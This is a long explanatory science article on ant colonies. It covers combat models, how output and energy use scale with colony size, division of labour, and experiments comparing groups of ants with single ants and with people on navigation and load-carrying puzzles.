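*Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, a conference abstract by Wills and Suarez, describes fights between fire ant colonies of equal total mass, some with many small workers and others with fewer large ones. The colonies fought in open arenas and in tunnels. Under Lanchester's laws, small workers should die at a lower rate in the open, where they can surround an opponent, than in tunnels. But mortality in the colonies with many small workers did not differ significantly between the two settings.

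In *Ant warfare*, Lymbery and colleagues argue that their result may help explain why invasive ants do well on disturbed land. Clearing undergrowth and fallen wood makes the ground simpler, which would help small, numerous ants surround larger ones. The researchers suggest that putting natural debris back could help native species. The idea is plausible, but disturbance also has effects unrelated to fighting. Fire ant queens, for example, choose ploughed ground for new nests.

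### What the equations leave out

Size is often a poor measure of strength, because many ants fight with chemicals. *Toxicity and utilization of chemical weapons* matched four species of *Monomorium*, a genus of small ants, with Argentine ants. Average mortality ranged from 2% in *M. antarcticum* to 97% in *M. smithii*, and the number of Argentine ants had no significant effect. In *Discovering Native Ant Species*, red fire ants started nearly all the fights with the tiny *M. chinense*, but in battles of ten against ten, about 80% of the fire ants were dead or dying within 36 hours. Against ten *Iridomyrmex anceps*, fire ants lost only 15% and killed nearly 75% of their opponents. The equations can represent venom as a higher value of s or t, but researchers then have to measure that value for each pair of species.

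In Lanchester's models, armies also start with all the fighters they will ever have. The biologist Mark Moffett describes how army ants and marauder ants bring up reinforcements behind the front and deploy workers by size. The number of workers a colony sends may also depend on what it is fighting over. In *Colony-level aggression escalates with the value of food resources*, researchers fed meat ant colonies either honey solution or tuna and then offered them tuna. Colonies fed honey sent more workers, and neighbouring colonies sent more to a contested bait when both valued it highly. A colony that arrives quickly with many ants can settle a contest before the strength of any one ant matters much.

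Staged battles take place in walled dishes that prevent retreat, so they meet the assumption of a fight to the death artificially. In the field, the weaker side can leave. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons note that some social animals judge a rival group partly by its size and are less likely to attack when badly outnumbered. Expected losses then decide the contest, even though few animals die.

Honeypot ants of the species *Myrmecocystus mimicus* judge a rival colony's strength through ritualized tournaments. Hölldobler (1981) found that they use this ritualized combat to defend only the parts of their range where they happen to forage and meet rivals at close quarters. Workers from the two colonies stretch their legs as if on stilts and strut past one another. Franks told O'Connell that large colonies have slightly larger workers, so an ant that passes ten smaller opponents has evidence that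 their colony is small. Lumsden and Hölldobler (1983) compared models of how workers might gather this information and suggested that each worker combines what it learns from many encounters. The side with the larger ants may then attack in earnest and enslave the loser.

Pfeiffer and Linsenmair suggest that ritual combat evolved because wars can kill huge numbers of workers in both colonies. Meat ants also use ritual combat to settle disputes with their own species. Lanchester's equations have no term for the value of what the colonies are fighting over, so they cannot predict when a fight is worth starting.

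### From the arena to the field

Results from small fights do not always hold for larger ones. In an earlier study of one-on-one fights between Argentine ants and *Lasius neglectus*, another invasive species, 90% of the Argentine ants and 35% of the *L. neglectus* died. *The Native Ant Lasius niger Can Limit the Access to Resources* instead used colony fragments of about a hundred workers with queens and brood, and only about 10% of the *L. neglectus* died. Fewer than 5% of the native *Lasius niger* died. Fights between a few ants leave out recruitment, which Argentine ants often depend on.

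Even a clear win by whole colonies in the laboratory is weak evidence that a species will dominate in the field. In *Do Dominant Native Ants Outcompete the Invasive Argentine Ant*, two larger native species, *Tapinoma nigerrimum* and *Lasius grandis*, beat Argentine ants both as individuals and as colonies. The researchers think this may be why Argentine ants are missing from the citrus groves of one of three areas they surveyed in the Algarve, in southern Portugal. But other differences between the areas could also explain the absence, and the laboratory fights cannot rule them out.

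Ants can also win without fighting. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons note that some ants remove food before rivals find it and others forage at temperatures that rivals cannot stand. Workers of one desert species drop stones around the nest entrances of other colonies, which keeps those colonies' foragers inside.

Staged fights can show how well an ant fights a given opponent on given ground, and so far they give little support to the square law. They cannot show why one side has more ants, because the researcher chooses the numbers. In the wild, numbers depend on how fast colonies raise workers and whether neighbouring nests fight one another. A meat ant colony that kills ten Argentine ants for every worker it loses will still run out of workers if the invaders can replace their dead more than ten times as fast as it can.

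## Comparisons across colonies: what changes as a colony grows

How fast a colony can replace its dead depends partly on how much brood each worker raises, and for decades biologists believed that output per worker fell as colonies grew. In 1964 the entomologist Charles Michener compiled published counts from the nests of 18 species of ants, bees and wasps. Larger colonies always produced more in total, but they produced less per female in 16 of the 18 species. If an insect does best on her own, it is hard to see why natural selection would favour colonies. This puzzle became known as Michener's paradox, and many later works repeated the decline in output per female as a rule.

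### Output per worker

Jeanne, Loope and colleagues (2022), in *Five decades of misunderstanding in the social Hymenoptera*, reexamined Michener's data and concluded that most of it did not measure efficiency. "Output" was usually the number of young in the nest on the day a researcher opened it. A small, new colony puts nearly everything into raising workers, whereas a mature one also feeds males and new queens, stores food and defends a bigger nest, work that a brood count leaves out. Michener's honeybee figures, for example, came from Massachusetts hives in spring, when the largest had begun to raise males. The researcher who collected the figures killed the male brood at each census, so it was never counted.

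Counting the young also treats an egg as equal to a nearly grown pupa. Jeanne and colleagues could compare the number of young with their weight in 28 data sets, and in 26 of them large colonies did better by weight than by number.

To combine the studies made since 1964, the team related a colony's output to its number of workers, N:

output = c · N^β

Output per worker scales as N^(β−1), where N is the number of workers, so it stays constant if β is 1 and falls as the colony grows if β is below 1. Across 49 species β was 0.95, which did not differ significantly from 1. For the groups with larger colonies, including ants, honeybees and yellowjackets, it was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.10). At 0.99, a colony ten times as large would produce about 2% less per worker on average, but the interval corresponds to a range from 22% less to 26% more.

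Of 45 analyses of ants, covering 24 species, 27 found no effect of colony size, 12 found a decline and six found an increase. "No effect" can also mean that a study had too few colonies to find one. *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies* (2024) reports no link between colony size and output per worker, but its tests had only a 28 to 58% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers assumed. Output per worker can also decline for reasons other than workers cooperating less well in large groups. In a 1985 laboratory experiment, small fire ant colonies raised 50% more brood per worker than colonies four times their size, but every colony had one queen, and she may not have laid enough eggs to occupy the larger workforce. Egg supply is a real limit for any species with a single queen.

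Michener's pattern does seem to hold in paper wasps that start nests without a swarm, and possibly in sweat bees. Most females in these small societies can still breed, and they compete to do so. *Predictors of nest growth* (2018) describes diminishing returns in the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*, and cites good evidence that a wasp of a given rank works less hard in a larger group.

### Growth, steadiness and survival

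Helpers can add more to a colony than their own share of the work, even if output per worker stays constant. Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025), in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, collected 20 nests of the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus* near Barcelona, each founded by one female. They removed none, roughly a quarter or roughly half of the newly emerged workers until the colony began to produce males. Twelve nests survived long enough to produce males and new queens. The number of these offspring rose in proportion to the number of workers, so output per worker did not change. But the number of offspring rose more than proportionally with the share of daughters that stayed, because early workers help to raise more workers.

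The team estimated that each adult raises 0.094 offspring a day and that workers die at a rate of 0.052 a day. If every daughter stays, the workforce compounds at about 4.2% a day (0.094 − 0.052). If half of them stay, it gains 4.7% and loses 5.2%, so it would slowly shrink without the founder's own contribution. Twelve colonies of one species are a small sample, but the researchers assigned the treatments at random, so the experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of colonies that already differed in size.

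Larger groups also have a steadier food supply. In 1991 John Wenzel and John Pickering pointed out that when foragers share what they find, a colony's income per head varies less than the luck of any one forager. If one forager's daily catch has standard deviation σ, the average catch of N independent foragers has standard deviation σ/√N, so with 100 foragers it varies a tenth as much. This matters for brood, because a larva that starves this week gains nothing from a surplus next week. The benefit has a limit, since foragers are not fully independent. A rainstorm keeps all of them at home, and ants on one trail succeed or fail together. If a fraction ρ of the variance is common to all foragers, the variance of the average is

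σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0.2, even an enormous colony would still have √0.2, or about 45%, of a lone forager's variation.

Larger colonies also have a survival advantage, which measures of efficiency leave out. Jeanne and colleagues excluded colonies that failed because they wanted to measure how well workers work, not how often nests are destroyed. Suppose a lone female raises five offspring if her nest survives, which happens 30% of the time, while females in a group of four raise four each and their nest survives 60% of the time. The lone female is more efficient, but she can expect only 1.5 offspring, compared with 2.4 for each group member. Di Pietro and colleagues found something like this when they re-analysed a worker-removal experiment on the sweat bee *Halictus scabiosae*. Larger nests provisioned fewer young per bee, but once failed nests were included, the return on each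 helper was constant or rising.

### Energy use

Larger ant colonies use less energy for their weight than smaller ones. Biologists describe how an animal's metabolic rate R, the energy it uses per second, depends on its mass M with the formula

R = a · M^b

For most animals, the exponent b is between 0.5 and 1, often near 3/4. In 2010, Chen Hou and colleagues reported that whole colonies of social insects follow much the same curve as single animals. That year, James Waters and colleagues also found an exponent of about 0.75 among colonies of one species, the seed-harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus*.

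With b = 0.75, a colony that doubles in mass uses 2^0.75 ≈ 1.68 times as much energy, so its energy use per gram falls by about 16% (1.68/2 = 0.84).

Pequeno and Glazier (2025), in *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants*, assembled measurements for 51 ant species and found that the exponent depends on how the ants live. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their exponents.

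| Species | Exponent b | Energy use after a doubling in mass | Change per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly plant-feeding | 0.69 | 1.61 times | −19% |
| Mostly predatory | 0.81 | 1.75 times | −12% |
| Workers of one kind | 0.75 | 1.68 times | −16% |
| Workers of varying size or shape | 0.89 | 1.85 times | −7% |

The confidence interval for species with varied workers extends to 1.00, so larger colonies of these species may save nothing.

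The usual explanations of metabolic scaling in single animals don't apply well to colonies. An animal takes in food and oxygen through surfaces, and if its shape stays the same, these grow only as the 2/3 power of its mass. A colony grows by adding ants, each with her own surface, so doubling the number of ants doubles the surface. Harrison, Biewener and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals*, add that laboratory colonies usually have plenty of food and air, so delivery is unlikely to be the limit. They also cite experiments in which changing a colony's size changed its metabolic rate, so size itself has an effect.

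One remaining explanation is that larger colonies may have larger workers, which use less energy per gram. Another is that specialists waste less effort. The exponents in the table count against a simple version of this second explanation, because species with specialized bodies save less energy as their colonies grow. Pequeno and Glazier suggest that castes use more energy but bring in more food.

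The ants may also move less. Within a species, workers in larger colonies are less active on average, though according to Harrison and colleagues this accounts for only part of the difference. *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* (2024) proposes a mechanism, based on harvester ants. If active ants that meet tend to make each other stop, and the number of meetings grows faster than the number of ants, then a smaller share of the ants will be active at any time in a larger colony. The model's predictions closely matched the measured metabolic scaling.

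If the ants save energy by resting, the saving may not be a gain in efficiency. A colony that uses 16% less energy per gram is more efficient only if it still gets as much done. The results on brood suggest that many large colonies do, but those results mostly come from different species and colonies than the energy measurements.

### Division of labour

Workers divide labour when they do different tasks and each sticks to her own. In many social insects, division of labour increases with colony size. A larger colony can keep a specialist busy, and she loses less time switching between jobs. It can also shorten the wait when one worker hands material to another. Jeanne timed nest building in the swarm-founding wasp *Polybia occidentalis*, in which some workers fetch wood pulp and water and others build. Colonies of about 500 wasps needed 57% as much time for a standard amount of building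 as colonies of about 30, and most of the difference came from shorter waits.

Some kinds of organization appear only above a certain colony size. Pharaoh's ants forage without much order until a colony has 600 to 700 workers, then switch to scent trails, which fade if too few ants renew them. In *Formica cunicularia*, a relative of wood ants, foragers in colonies of a hundred both collect honeydew from aphids and carry it home. In colonies of a thousand, some collect honeydew, some guard the aphids and others search for more.

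No one needs to assign these roles. In a model that Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg published in 1996, a task gives off a stimulus s, such as the smell of hungry larvae, and a worker with threshold θ takes it up with probability

P = s² / (s² + θ²)

When the stimulus from hungry larvae is 5, a worker with a threshold of 5 responds half the time, and one with a threshold of 10 responds a fifth of the time. The first worker feeds the larvae, which lowers the stimulus, so the second rarely starts. In a tiny group, the stimulus swings widely because at times no worker responds, and eventually all of them do. In a larger group, the stimulus is steadier, and small differences between workers turn into lasting roles.

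In 2018, Yuko Ulrich and colleagues tested the effect of group size in the clonal raider ant (*Ooceraea biroi*), a queenless species whose workers lay unfertilized eggs that develop into near-copies of themselves. They used cameras to track groups of one to 16 workers of the same age and nearly the same genes, with brood in proportion to the number of workers. In larger groups, the ants differed more in how much they left the nest, and each ant behaved more consistently. This division of labour appeared in groups as small as six. Larger groups also neglected tasks less often and produced more offspring per ant. In the team's model, most of the gain in steadiness came from having more ants and a smaller part from specialization.

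This is strong evidence that size can produce specialization, because the researchers chose the size and kept the ants as alike as they could. It does not show what happens between 16 ants and 16,000. Specialists are also not always better at their work. Anna Dornhaus reported in 2008 that specialists in the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* were no more efficient than other workers. The following year, she and two colleagues found that larger colonies of the same species did not have more specialized workers, though they had more inactive ones.

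### Idle workers

In many ant colonies, a large share of the workers are inactive at any given moment, and some do almost nothing for weeks. The most common explanation is that they are a reserve. Daniel Charbonneau, Takao Sasaki and Dornhaus tested this in 2017 on colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*. When they removed the most active workers, previously inactive ones took over within a week, and the colony was as active as before. When they removed the most inactive workers instead, no other workers became inactive in their place, even after two weeks. Inactive ants can therefore serve as a reserve, but a colony can go at least two weeks without replacing it.

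Idle workers might have other uses. Some are young and still maturing, and some may store food in their bodies. Rest can also prevent traffic jams. In a 2018 study of fire ants digging narrow tunnels, the physicist Daniel Goldman's group found that about 30% of the ants did 70% of the work, and a model and robot experiments showed that this unequal effort kept the tunnels from clogging. Other explanations don't require idleness to benefit the colony. A worker that could still lay eggs might be saving her strength, and in the threshold model, ants with high thresholds stay idle because others always respond first.

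Different explanations can be true in different species, and few experiments have compared them in the same colonies. The explanations matter for comparisons of output because worker counts include idle workers. A colony with a large reserve of idle workers will look inefficient on an ordinary day, even if the reserve saves it after a raid.

### Cheaper workers

A colony can also raise more workers if each one requires fewer resources. Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification* by measuring ants' cuticle, or outer skeleton. The cuticle protects an insect against predators, disease and drying out, but it takes a lot of nitrogen and scarce minerals to build.

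The team used three-dimensional X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species. Most were ant workers, but the sample also included queens, males, and nine wasps and other relatives for comparison. Software traced the cuticle, the outermost layer, in each slice of a scan and added up its volume. The results agreed closely with hand tracing on 14 specimens. Cuticle ranged from 6.6% of a worker's body volume in a species of *Plagiolepis* to 35% in the small-colony fungus grower *Apterostigma megacephala*. Because cuticle volume rises with body size, the team compared each species' cuticle volume with the amount expected for its size.

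Closely related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so the team used a family tree of ants to avoid treating them as independent evidence. Among the 325 species with complete data, those with larger colonies had thinner armour for their body size (P < 0.001). Excluding body size, colony size contributed 44% of the model's explanatory power, diet 37%, average temperature 12% and spines 7%. Predators and fungus growers had thicker armour than omnivores, probably because their food contains more nitrogen. Ants in warmer regions had somewhat thicker armour, but the links with temperature and spines disappeared when the team used a newer family tree with fewer species.

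Matte and colleagues found that ant species with larger colonies tended to have slightly larger workers, contrary to an earlier proposal that ants built large colonies by shrinking their workers. Leafcutters and army ants have colonies of millions and reasonably thick armour, which their diets may make possible, but leafcutters still have thinner armour than their relatives with small colonies.

Thin armour might allow large colonies by freeing nutrients for more workers. Large colonies might also need less armour, because nestmates share the defence and the colony can replace lost workers. The team compared four causal models on 172 species and 200 possible family trees. Models in which armour affects colony size consistently fitted better than models with the reverse effect, but by less than 2 points on a model-comparison score similar to the AIC. By the usual conversion, the better model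 had less than 2.7 times the support of the other. This is weak evidence, and both effects could occur and reinforce each other.

The study also found that lineages with thinner armour diversified faster. A lineage's diversification rate is the rate at which it forms new species minus the rate at which it loses them. The link was significant with four of the six methods used to estimate this rate, and nearly significant with the other two. The study found no link between diversification and either colony size (data for 1,616 species) or worker size. Matte suggests that ants that need less nitrogen can settle in poorer habitats, but nobody has tested this.

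Ant lineages with large colonies did not diversify faster, although one would expect them to if large numbers of workers were the main cause of ants' success. But the number of species in a lineage does not measure its dominance, and a few species with huge colonies could still outweigh and displace many others.

### Limits of comparing species

The colony size result also rests on rougher data than the armour result. Most published figures give the number of workers in one nest, which understates the size of colonies spread over several nests. Random errors in these figures make a real link harder to find. The team also averaged diversification rates by genus, so the 1,616 species provide far fewer than 1,616 independent tests.

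Both large comparisons filled gaps with data from relatives. Matte and colleagues took most diets from the genus rather than the species, and Pequeno and Glazier had direct measurements of position in the food chain for only 13 of their 51 species. Their energy data cover mostly colonies of no more than a few hundred workers, because a whole colony has to fit into a chamber. Some large colonies had to be split up, and the data include no army ants. The energy curve is therefore least certain for the species with the most workers, which feature most in claims about dominance.

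A pattern found across species may also not hold for a single colony as it grows. Larger harvester ant colonies have a smaller share of active workers, but across ant species Pequeno and Glazier found no obvious relationship between colony size and the share of workers that forage. Output per worker is roughly constant within many species, but Jeanne and colleagues leave open whether leafcutters turn food into new queens and males more efficiently than species with small colonies.

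Comparisons among ants also have no solitary species as a baseline, because every living ant descends from social ancestors. They can show what happens to societies as they grow, but not what ants first gained by living in them. Bees and wasps are better suited to that question, since some species still nest alone and in others females can nest alone or in groups. *The evolution of eusociality* (2019) reports that in the simplest of their societies, one or two workers are enough to raise a queen's output, and that it often rises linearly as more workers join.

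## Laboratory tests: when a group of ants does better than one ant

There are no solitary ant species to compare with colonies, but a researcher can isolate one worker and give her a problem that whole colonies also have to solve. The comparison is fair only if the problem is the same for both. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* therefore recommends puzzles that suit one animal or many and resemble challenges they meet in nature, such as getting food through a narrow gap.

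### How ants settle on one path

In experiments published in 1989 and 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues in Brussels had Argentine ants cross a bridge that split into two branches and joined up again. When the branches were equally long, the ants used both at first. These ants lay scent on the way out and on the way home, and by chance one branch soon had slightly more of it. More ants followed the stronger scent and added to it, until most ants were using that branch. The favoured branch varied from trial to trial.

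The team described the chance that the next ant takes branch A with the formula

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

Here A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch, used as a measure of the scent there. A larger k means that more ants must pass before scent has much effect, and a larger n means that ants respond more sharply to a difference in scent between the branches. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for n fitted the experiments.

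Suppose 20 ants have taken branch A and 10 have taken branch B. The next ant takes A with probability 40² / (40² + 30²) = 1,600 / 2,500, or 64%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of ants, and for n = 1 as a comparison.

| Ants so far on A and B | Chance of A if n = 2 | Chance of A if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 52% | 51% |
| 20 and 10 | 64% | 57% |
| 80 and 20 | 86% | 71% |
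| 180 and 20 | 96% | 83% |

With n = 2, once 80 of the first 100 ants have taken A, the next ant has an 86% chance of taking it too, so A's share keeps rising. With n = 1, each branch of an initially unmarked bridge would usually end up with between 35 and 65% of the ants. The colony settles on a single path only because ants respond more than proportionally to scent.

When Goss and colleagues made one branch twice as long as the other, most colonies chose the short one. Ants that happened to take the short branch reached the food and came back sooner, so that branch had more scent on it early on. The colony could find the shorter path without any ant needing to compare the two lengths.

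The formula describes traffic at a fork but doesn't explain how an ant moves. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, researchers tracked ants in an open arena and estimated the scent around each one. The ants turned in proportion to the difference in scent between left and right, divided by the total scent. This response is gentler than n = 2 seems to imply, but simulated ants that followed the rule with some random error in direction still formed trails and reproduced the earlier bridge results.

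Trails can also split traffic. According to *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour*, a colony offered two food sources chooses between them at random when few ants leave the nest. As more ants leave, a trail forms to one source, and when that source becomes crowded, a second trail forms to the other. Crowding also split traffic on bridges in a 2004 study by Audrey Dussutour and colleagues. Black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) mostly used one branch of a wide bridge, but on a narrow bridge they split evenly between the branches, because ants that met at the fork pushed one another onto the other branch.

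### When the trail leads the wrong way

The feedback that lets a colony agree on a path also makes that choice hard to change. Goss and colleagues gave some Argentine ants only the long branch and added the short one half an hour later. Most ants stayed on the long branch, which already had a strong trail.

Colonies can get stuck on poor food in the same way. In 1990 Ralph Beckers, Deneubourg, Goss and Jacques Pasteels reported that black garden ants chose the richer of two sugar solutions when both were offered at the same time. But if the weaker solution was offered first, the ants kept going to it after the richer one appeared. Pavement ants (*Tetramorium caespitum*) did switch to the richer solution. Their scouts lead groups of nestmates directly to food as well as laying trails, so a new source can attract ants before it has a strong trail.

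Other species have different ways to avoid getting stuck on a poor trail. Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding branches with a repellent scent. In 2009 Dussutour and colleagues found that big-headed ants could switch when the better of two foods changed. In their model, this ability came partly from ants that stray from the trail at random, because if every ant followed the trail, the colony would never discover that the other food had improved.

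The most extreme failure is the circular mill, which observers have seen mostly in army ants. These ants are nearly blind and follow scent closely. If a group loses contact with the rest of the raid and its leading ants meet their own trail, the group can walk in a circle. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a mill in British Guiana that was about 370 metres around, in which an ant took two and a half hours to complete a lap. In 1944 the American psychologist Theodore Schneirla described a much smaller one on Barro Colorado Island, Panama. Several hundred ants circled for a day, and by the next day most were dead. Schneirla thought that mills are rare in the wild because uneven ground usually breaks the circle.

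Each ant in a mill is behaving normally, following the ant or the scent ahead of her. This works well as long as some ants have outside information about where the food or the nest is.

### One ant and many nests

*Temnothorax* ants live in colonies small enough to nest in a rock crevice or a hollow acorn. If a researcher destroys their nest, scouts look for a new one, and each scout that finds a good site recruits others to it. Once enough ants have gathered there, they carry the rest of the colony over. A lone worker with some brood will also look for a new home, which makes these ants convenient for comparing groups with individuals.

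Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, tested whether too many options would overwhelm a lone ant. They offered lone workers and whole colonies either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight nests, four of each. Lone ants usually picked the good nest when there were two, but with eight they chose good ones only 50% of the time, no better than chance, according to Science News. Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight. Within a colony, each ant visited only one or two of the sites, while a lone ant had to visit more to learn as much.

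The lone ants' success with two nests suggests that isolation does not make a worker perform badly at everything. This is so even though a worker hardly ever has to choose a home alone in nature.

A colony can compare nests even if no ant has seen more than one of them, though individual ants can also compare two nests directly. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which an ant either rejects a nest and keeps searching or accepts it and starts recruiting. Ants accept better nests more often, so recruitment builds up faster there.

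Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, timed how long lone ants and colonies took to move into a new nest, since the time should depend on how they choose. If a decision-maker weighs one option against the other, two options should take longer than one. If it judges the options separately and takes the first to reach some threshold, two should be quicker, because only the faster one determines the time.

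With two nests to choose from instead of one, lone ants took longer and colonies took less time (p = 0.04 in both cases). Colonies that ended up in the poor nest moved much faster when a good nest was also available than when the poor nest was the only option. This also fits a race between recruitment to the two nests, since the poor nest wins only when its recruitment happens to go quickly. But neither model fitted perfectly, because lone ants that chose the poor nest were no slower with two options. With only two nests, colonies were no more accurate than lone ants. They chose the poor nest in 18% of trials, compared with 16% for lone ants.

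Colonies also resist decoys. In many animals, adding an option that nobody should choose changes the preference between two others. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how Pratt and Susan Edwards tested this with the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus*. One nest was dark inside, which the ants like, but had a large entrance that is hard to defend. The other had a smaller entrance but was brighter inside. Adding a third nest that was clearly worse than one of these did not change the colonies' preferences. In later tests on *Temnothorax rugatulus*, decoys did sway lone ants.

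### Hard choices and easy ones

In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) again had *Temnothorax* colonies and lone ants choose between two nests, and varied how much the nests differed in quality. Colonies were more likely than lone ants to choose the better nest when the difference was small, but less likely when it was large.

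Colonies do better than single ants on hard choices because they combine many judgements. If 11 ants each have a 60% chance of being right and vote independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. Recruitment works roughly this way, but the judgements are not independent, because an ant that follows a recruiter to a nest is more likely to end up supporting it. If the first few scouts happen to favour the worse nest, recruitment can commit the colony to it before enough ants have found the better one. On an easy choice, a lone ant that visits both nests rarely makes this mistake. National Geographic likewise attributes the colonies' errors to less effort spent comparing the options.

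Difficulty also depends on how the options differ. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more ways, and didn't take longer to decide. The study did not test lone ants, which might show a different pattern.

A larger group sometimes responds differently from a smaller one without responding better. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, warmed the floor under colonies of the clonal raider ant until the ants left. Larger colonies left at higher temperatures. In the researchers' model, ants that are already moving excite their neighbours, while the colony as a whole inhibits movement, and the balance depends on colony size. No ant needs to know how large the colony is. The experiment didn't test whether leaving at a higher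 temperature helps a large colony.

### Carrying a load past obstacles

Longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) are about three millimetres long, and groups of them carry food far too heavy for one ant. The physicist Ofer Feinerman and his group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel have studied how the ants steer.

Most carriers pull in whatever direction the load is already moving. An ant that has just joined knows the way to the nest and pulls towards it for a few seconds before she starts to follow the others. *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* explains why group size matters. A small group wastes effort in a tug of war, and a single ant carries a small item faster and along a straighter path. In a medium-sized group, the carriers pull together well but a newcomer can still change their direction. When more than a hundred ants carried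 a ring four centimetres in radius, they kept moving in the same direction so persistently that they couldn't get it out of a U-shaped barrier, while groups carrying a ring one centimetre in radius did get past.

Medium-sized groups get a load around obstacles by swinging from side to side. In *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021), researchers blocked a load's path to the nest. The ants pulling towards the nest kept the load near the barrier while the followers kept it moving, so it travelled back and forth along the barrier in increasingly regular swings until it could pass the end. The same two forces carry a load straight to the nest on open ground, so no ant has to sense the obstacle or change her behaviour.

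*Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* describes an experiment in which ants carried a ring across a 70 by 50 centimetre board scattered at random with small cubes. The ants got through much faster than a load bumping about at random would have, because the ants around the ring let the group sense a way through from farther away. But Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that the group would get stuck in dead ends if individual ants did not use their own knowledge of the route to free it.

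### Ants and people on the same puzzle

Only ants and people regularly work in groups to carry loads much larger than themselves, so Feinerman's team could give both the same problem. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025, online December 2024), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues used a version of the "piano movers" puzzle, in which the solver had to get a T-shaped object through two narrow slits that connected three chambers. The obvious move, pushing the long end of the T through the first slit, leads to a dead end.

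For the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the team built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions. Ants attempted it alone or in groups of about seven or 80, and people attempted it alone or in groups of six to nine or 26. The ants' load smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the last slit. The people's load had wheels, and its handles measured how hard each person pulled. Some groups of people could talk freely. Others were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses so that they could communicate only through the load, as the ants did.

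In *My Notes on When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, Marco Giancotti reports from the paper that very few single ants solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always did, given enough tries. About 60% of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 75% of groups that could talk and about 17% of silent groups. The talking groups were much slower, but only because they discussed each move.

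Larger groups of ants did better because they moved more steadily. When a few ants carried the T, it wandered almost at random. When 80 carried it, a single ant could hardly change its direction, so the T slid along a wall until it came to an opening. The researchers describe this persistence as a short-term memory that only the group has. Simulated ants that pulled towards the nest for about ten seconds and then followed the others performed similarly without calculating anything, so the institute's statement that the real ants acted in a "calculated and strategic manner" goes too far.

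People understood the shape of the problem, so they searched fewer possibilities. The silent groups did badly because members quickly followed the first few to pull, who tended to choose the obvious move. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people backed the move they expected others to choose instead of the one they thought best. Talking removed this problem, but according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, talking groups performed only about as well as their average member and worse than their best one.

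On average people beat ants, and only the best ant groups did better than the worst human ones, though news reports often presented the result as a victory for ants. Feinerman told the magazine Nautilus that a single person has an easier time with the puzzle than a large group of ants. Ants gained more from working in groups partly because a single ant almost never succeeded, while a single person usually did, which left people less room for improvement.

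The puzzle is also especially hard for silent groups. Solving it requires a series of moves that look wrong, and a person at one corner of a large load can't see the whole maze. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, people who could communicate only by moving had to gather on the largest of four sites. In most conditions they succeeded in nearly 75% of trials or more, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Groups without speech can evidently agree on a good answer when members can judge the options directly.

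### Pulling harder in a team

In tests of strength, individuals usually contribute less as their team grows. The French engineer Max Ringelmann reported this in 1913 for people pulling on ropes, and psychologists attribute it to poor coordination and members trying less hard.

Weaver ants (*Oecophylla smaragdina*) build nests by forming chains that pull leaves together, while other workers glue the leaves with silk from the larvae. For *Superefficient teamwork in weaver ants* (2025), Daniele Carlesso and colleagues had teams of different sizes pull on an artificial leaf attached to a force meter. The average pull per ant almost doubled as the teams grew.

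Arrangement mattered as well as number. One long chain of ants pulled harder than several short ones, according to Smithsonian magazine. Ants at the front and middle crouched and pulled, while those at the rear stretched out their hind legs and held on. The team calls this a force ratchet because the ants at the rear stop the leaf from springing back, which preserves the force the others have produced. The ratchet depends on unusually sticky feet, so ants in general don't have this advantage. The researchers note in ScienceAlert that when other scientists pulled apart balls of fire ants, larger balls resisted less per ant.

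The desert ant *Novomessor cockerelli* is good at moving large items but, like many ants, often moves them more slowly in a group than alone. Buffin, Sasaki and Pratt (2018), in *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, suspected that this happens because ants spread around a load face different ways and pull against one another. They tested the idea with groups of one to four ants carrying specially arranged loads. The results did not support it, so the cause of the slowdown remains unclear.

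### Which problems colonies can solve

Groups of ants have found routes through mazes, chosen among nests, divided traffic between paths and moved loads that no member could move alone. The evidence is weaker that colonies assign work to the ants best suited to it. *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant* found that specialist rock ants were no more efficient than other workers, and that colonies did not give tasks to the most efficient workers. The colonies seem better at getting enough ants to a task than at choosing the most efficient ones.

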